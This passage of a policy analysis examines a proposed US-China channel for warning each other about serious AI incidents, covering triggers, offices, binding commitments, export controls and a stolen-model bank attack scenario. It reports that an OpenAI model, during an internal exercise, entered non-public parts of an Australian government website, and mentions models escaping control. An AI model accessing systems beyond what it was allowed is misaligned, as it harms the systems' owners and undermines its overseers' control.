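| Military crisis memorandum | Further work promised | To sign as soon as possible | Planned |

### How a warning would travel

The published agreement on the incident channel is one sentence long. Bessent has added that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Officials would have to settle at least what triggers a warning, who sends and receives it, what it contains and what happens next before the channel could work.

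An incident that OpenAI disclosed shows how hard it is to decide which incidents to report. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the site had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. A quick message from Washington could have stopped them from treating it as espionage. But because nobody was hurt and no private data was known to have leaked, it is unclear whether anyone in Washington would have considered the incident serious enough to report.

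Two proposals come close to a list of triggers for the channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an outside plan, would cover misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, and unintended effects across borders. Hostile acts that one government blames on the other would go through other channels. The Chinese proposal, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November AI dialogue discuss?"), comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that is tied to China's state broadcaster and often signals official thinking. It focuses mostly on models that escape or get out of control, and proposes that the two countries first agree on grades of risk, so that both mean the same thing by a major risk.

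The two lists overlap well. However, the American plan excludes hostile acts, which is a problem because in the first hours nobody may know whether an attack is the work of a government, a gang or a faulty program. If officials use the line only for events they have already judged not hostile, they will use it too late. It would be better to let them report events they can't yet explain, and say so openly.

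A government sending a warning would also depend on the companies that run AI models, since they will usually notice trouble first. A company may hesitate to report an accident that could frighten customers or bring in regulators, especially if it knows that its report will be passed to a rival state. Each country would therefore need its own rule on when companies must tell the government about accidents before the channel between governments could convey much information.

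The governments have not named an office to receive messages. Whoever receives one must be able to read it, judge it and reach someone with the power to act. A ministry that negotiates tariffs may not have technical staff on duty at night. Lines between the two governments have also failed for political reasons. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

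| Step | What officials have said | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious" incident involving one's own models | The threshold; whether military systems count |
| Sender | Either government | Which office; what companies must tell it |
| Receiver | The other government | Which office; whether it has staff at all hours |
| Content | Nothing public | Minimum facts; protection of secrets |
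| Speed | Swift notice | Any deadline |
| Follow-up | Nothing public | Acknowledgement, questions, help, a later report |

The last row obscures a disagreement over whether commitments should be binding. The American plan would make the channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. Yuyuan Tantian writes that the mechanism cannot remain a verbal promise, and that the two sides should set deadlines, agree on what information to share and decide what happens when one of them fails to report. The Chinese version would be more useful if it worked. But a government that faces a penalty for late reports has a reason to deny that an incident happened at all, and a rival can seldom prove otherwise. A voluntary channel will therefore probably carry more warnings, at least in the early years.

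According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the missing criteria are the central weakness. Washington and Moscow kept up crisis contacts during the Cold War, but in his view the United States and China still don't agree on when an incident deserves notice or how to respond to one. A technical fault could therefore be mistaken for an attack, even with the line in place.

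Several specialists think practice matters more than the wording. Under the outside plan, operators would regularly exchange non-emergency messages over the line so that they know each other and notice when something is wrong. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren recommend standing meetings modelled on the talks that the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998 about encounters at sea. They conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024, which left the two navies without them during a period of high tension.

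### A stolen model and two countries' banks

Suppose a criminal gang bribes an engineer at an American laboratory and copies the weights of an unreleased model. The gang uses the model to find a flaw in payment software that banks in the United States and China run. Within a week, money starts disappearing from accounts in New York and Shanghai.

Without a warning, Chinese investigators would find attack code more sophisticated than any known gang has written, and might trace its style to an American model. They would reasonably suspect the US government. American investigators, knowing a model was missing, would suspect that Chinese intelligence had stolen it and was attacking a few Chinese banks as cover. Each government might retaliate against the other for something neither had done.

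If the laboratory noticed the theft on the first day and told Washington, Washington could send Beijing a short message naming the payment software, the date of the theft and the traces that the attack leaves in a bank's records. Chinese regulators could then tell banks to isolate the software before the gang reached them. If the gang's servers were in China, the police could seize them. Police from the two countries have cooperated recently, arresting dozens of suspects in joint drug cases, according to Xinhua.

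But a guilty government would also have a reason to send this message, because blaming a gang is the obvious cover story for a state attack. Some illustrative figures show how much a warning should change the view of a sceptical official in Beijing.

Say the official starts out believing that there is a 40 per cent chance that the US government is behind the attack, and a 60 per cent chance that criminals are. An innocent American government would send a warning in 80 per cent of such cases. A guilty one would send a false warning in 40 per cent. After a warning arrives, the chance that the US government is guilty is:

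(0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 25 per cent

The message has helped, but a one-in-four chance of a state attack is still alarming. Suppose instead that the warning includes traces that Chinese banks can look for in their own records, and that these turn out to be right and lead to the gang. A guilty government would rarely hand over evidence that good, perhaps in 10 per cent of cases. The chance of guilt then falls to:

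(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) = about 8 per cent

The receiver does not need to trust the sender if the message contains facts the receiver can check for itself. A second, independent sensor makes a missile warning more believable for the same reason. This works less well when the only evidence is on the sender's computers, as it would be in the first hours after a laboratory loses control of a model, before the model has done any damage elsewhere.

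Checkable facts are also the ones a rival can exploit. A message that names an unrepaired flaw shows Chinese intelligence where American banks are vulnerable. News that a powerful model is out of its developer's control might prompt others, including the Chinese state, to look for a copy. Chinese officials could ask reasonable questions about what the model can do and learn a good deal about American research from the answers. Either government could also send a false alarm to make the other shut down its own payment system, or to see how fast it responds.

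Officials could limit the damage by sending information in stages. The first message might give only the time, the kind of system under attack and a way to block it. Details of the flaw could follow once a repair is ready. This would delay the details, and the banks have little time. An American official would have to decide within hours how much to tell a government they suspect of spying on American laboratories. A rule written beforehand would make that decision easier.

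A gang would not need to steal a Chinese model, because China's leading developers publish the weights of their best ones. Attacks using a downloaded model would come steadily, with no theft to report and no obvious moment to send a warning. The channel suits accidents and thefts better than this kind of misuse, which may well be the more common danger.

### Chips, theft and the people in charge

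The most persistent dispute is over chips. American officials have kept export controls out of the AI talks, as they did in Geneva. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also restrict Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them because China wanted to build its own.

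Xi's remark in September about not guarding against each other was probably a polite reference to this policy. The Shenzhen meeting still went ahead, so the controls do not prevent the leaders from talking. They would, however, affect the incident channel. A useful accident report explains where a model was running and on what hardware. If a Chinese company had trained the model on restricted chips, or on rented ones in a third country, such a report would incriminate the company, giving it every reason to leave out the details or send nothing.

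The accusations of theft do similar harm on the American side. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil its models. An American official who believes this will hesitate to send Beijing anything that describes how a model behaves. Distillation also makes "theft" hard to define in any list of triggers. American companies regard large-scale distillation as theft, while a Chinese developer can answer that it paid for the service and used the output. If Washington reported distillation through the incident channel, the channel would soon become another place for complaints. The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking ran into trouble over the similar question of why someone had taken a secret.

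After Shenzhen, Bessent linked safety to rivalry, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official who calls the other side's models dangerous will find it awkward to ask for frank reports about them, but presumably has more reason to want those reports.

Finance officials lead the talks for both governments, which is unusual for a security subject. Bessent and He meet often, their presidents listen to them, and an attack on banks would fall within their work. They have also produced a result within months, after more than two years without an official meeting on AI. But the AI talks are now tied to negotiations over tariffs and soybeans. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, as Ng reports, and if it collapses, the AI talks may collapse too. Bessent also lacks control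 of the chip rules, which belong to the Commerce Department, and he has had to play down differences with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over how strict they should be.

It is also unclear how many technical experts take part, because neither side has published a full list of those who discussed AI in New York. In a July Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urged each government to send senior officials together with people who understand the systems.

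The two governments differ over what the talks are for. American officials mainly want to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists and to avoid misunderstandings. Chinese officials accept those aims but add development and access. Guo spoke in May of the "common welfare of the international community", and Xi regularly pairs risks with benefits. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points to a difference in emphasis as early as the Geneva talks, with American officials presenting contact on AI risks as part of "responsibly managing competition" and Chinese officials stressing the implementation of what the two leaders had agreed.

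### What the talks should cover

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most modest proposal, which is probably also the easiest to carry out. They want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical good practice, without negotiation, about cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Neither government would have to give anything up, so neither would have much reason to leave the talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings also suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could delay even that. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thinks the two governments may prefer to build some trust first through talks on farm trade, which is an even easier subject.

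The drawback of leaving out open-source policy is that it also leaves out the most direct question about non-state actors, which is whether a developer should publish a model that can help someone break into a bank. The two delegations could compare testing methods for years while the models they are worried about remain free to download.

Abiri would go further and have the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has put something close to this on the American agenda. But agreeing on what every developer must do is very different from comparing how each country assesses models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, again opposed global regulation. Parallel national rules, which each government could call its own, would be easier for him to accept than joint rules.

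A still broader bargain would include looser limits on chips, which are what China wants most. In return, Beijing might promise, for example, that Chinese developers would withhold the weights of models with serious hacking abilities. Neither government has proposed such a trade in its published texts. Unlike the narrow exchange, it would offer each side something of value. But China could keep the chips and resume publishing weights. Washington could then restore the controls but could not take back chips already delivered, and neither government could recall a model once people had downloaded it.

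American sceptics fear that talks reward China for behaviour it ought to change anyway, or give officials a reason to hold back on controls to keep relations smooth. The former Biden official who wrote for CFR therefore favours talks on a few subjects and maximum pressure on everything else. In November, Washington tightened the chip rules and Xi still welcomed Trump and called for more coordination on AI. This partly supports the official's view, but it does not show that pressure helps. China has so far agreed only to steps that require little sacrifice, and Chinese developers have more to hide each time the rules get stricter.

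In China, the worry is that Washington will set the agenda and expect Beijing to accept it. The White House announced a name that China does not use for the technology, and Bessent listed topics that do not appear in China's official summary. Yuyuan Tantian writes that China must participate fully in the discussion and that other countries should also have a voice, because everyone will live with the consequences. But the account is also somewhat hopeful about the United States. It quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could move faster than the federal government and build trust first. A state cannot conduct foreign policy, but most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, so its rules on reporting accidents could lay some of the groundwork for national rules.

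Xiao argues that practical cooperation can continue alongside competition. The incident channel would test this more than the dialogue does, because it has to work even when relations are at their worst. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump in both September and November, and another dispute over the island could lead Beijing to suspend the AI dialogue, as it did the maritime talks. Officials could protect the channel by running it separately from the dialogue, with its own staff and a written understanding that it stays open when other contacts are suspended. Nothing the two governments have published includes such a provision.
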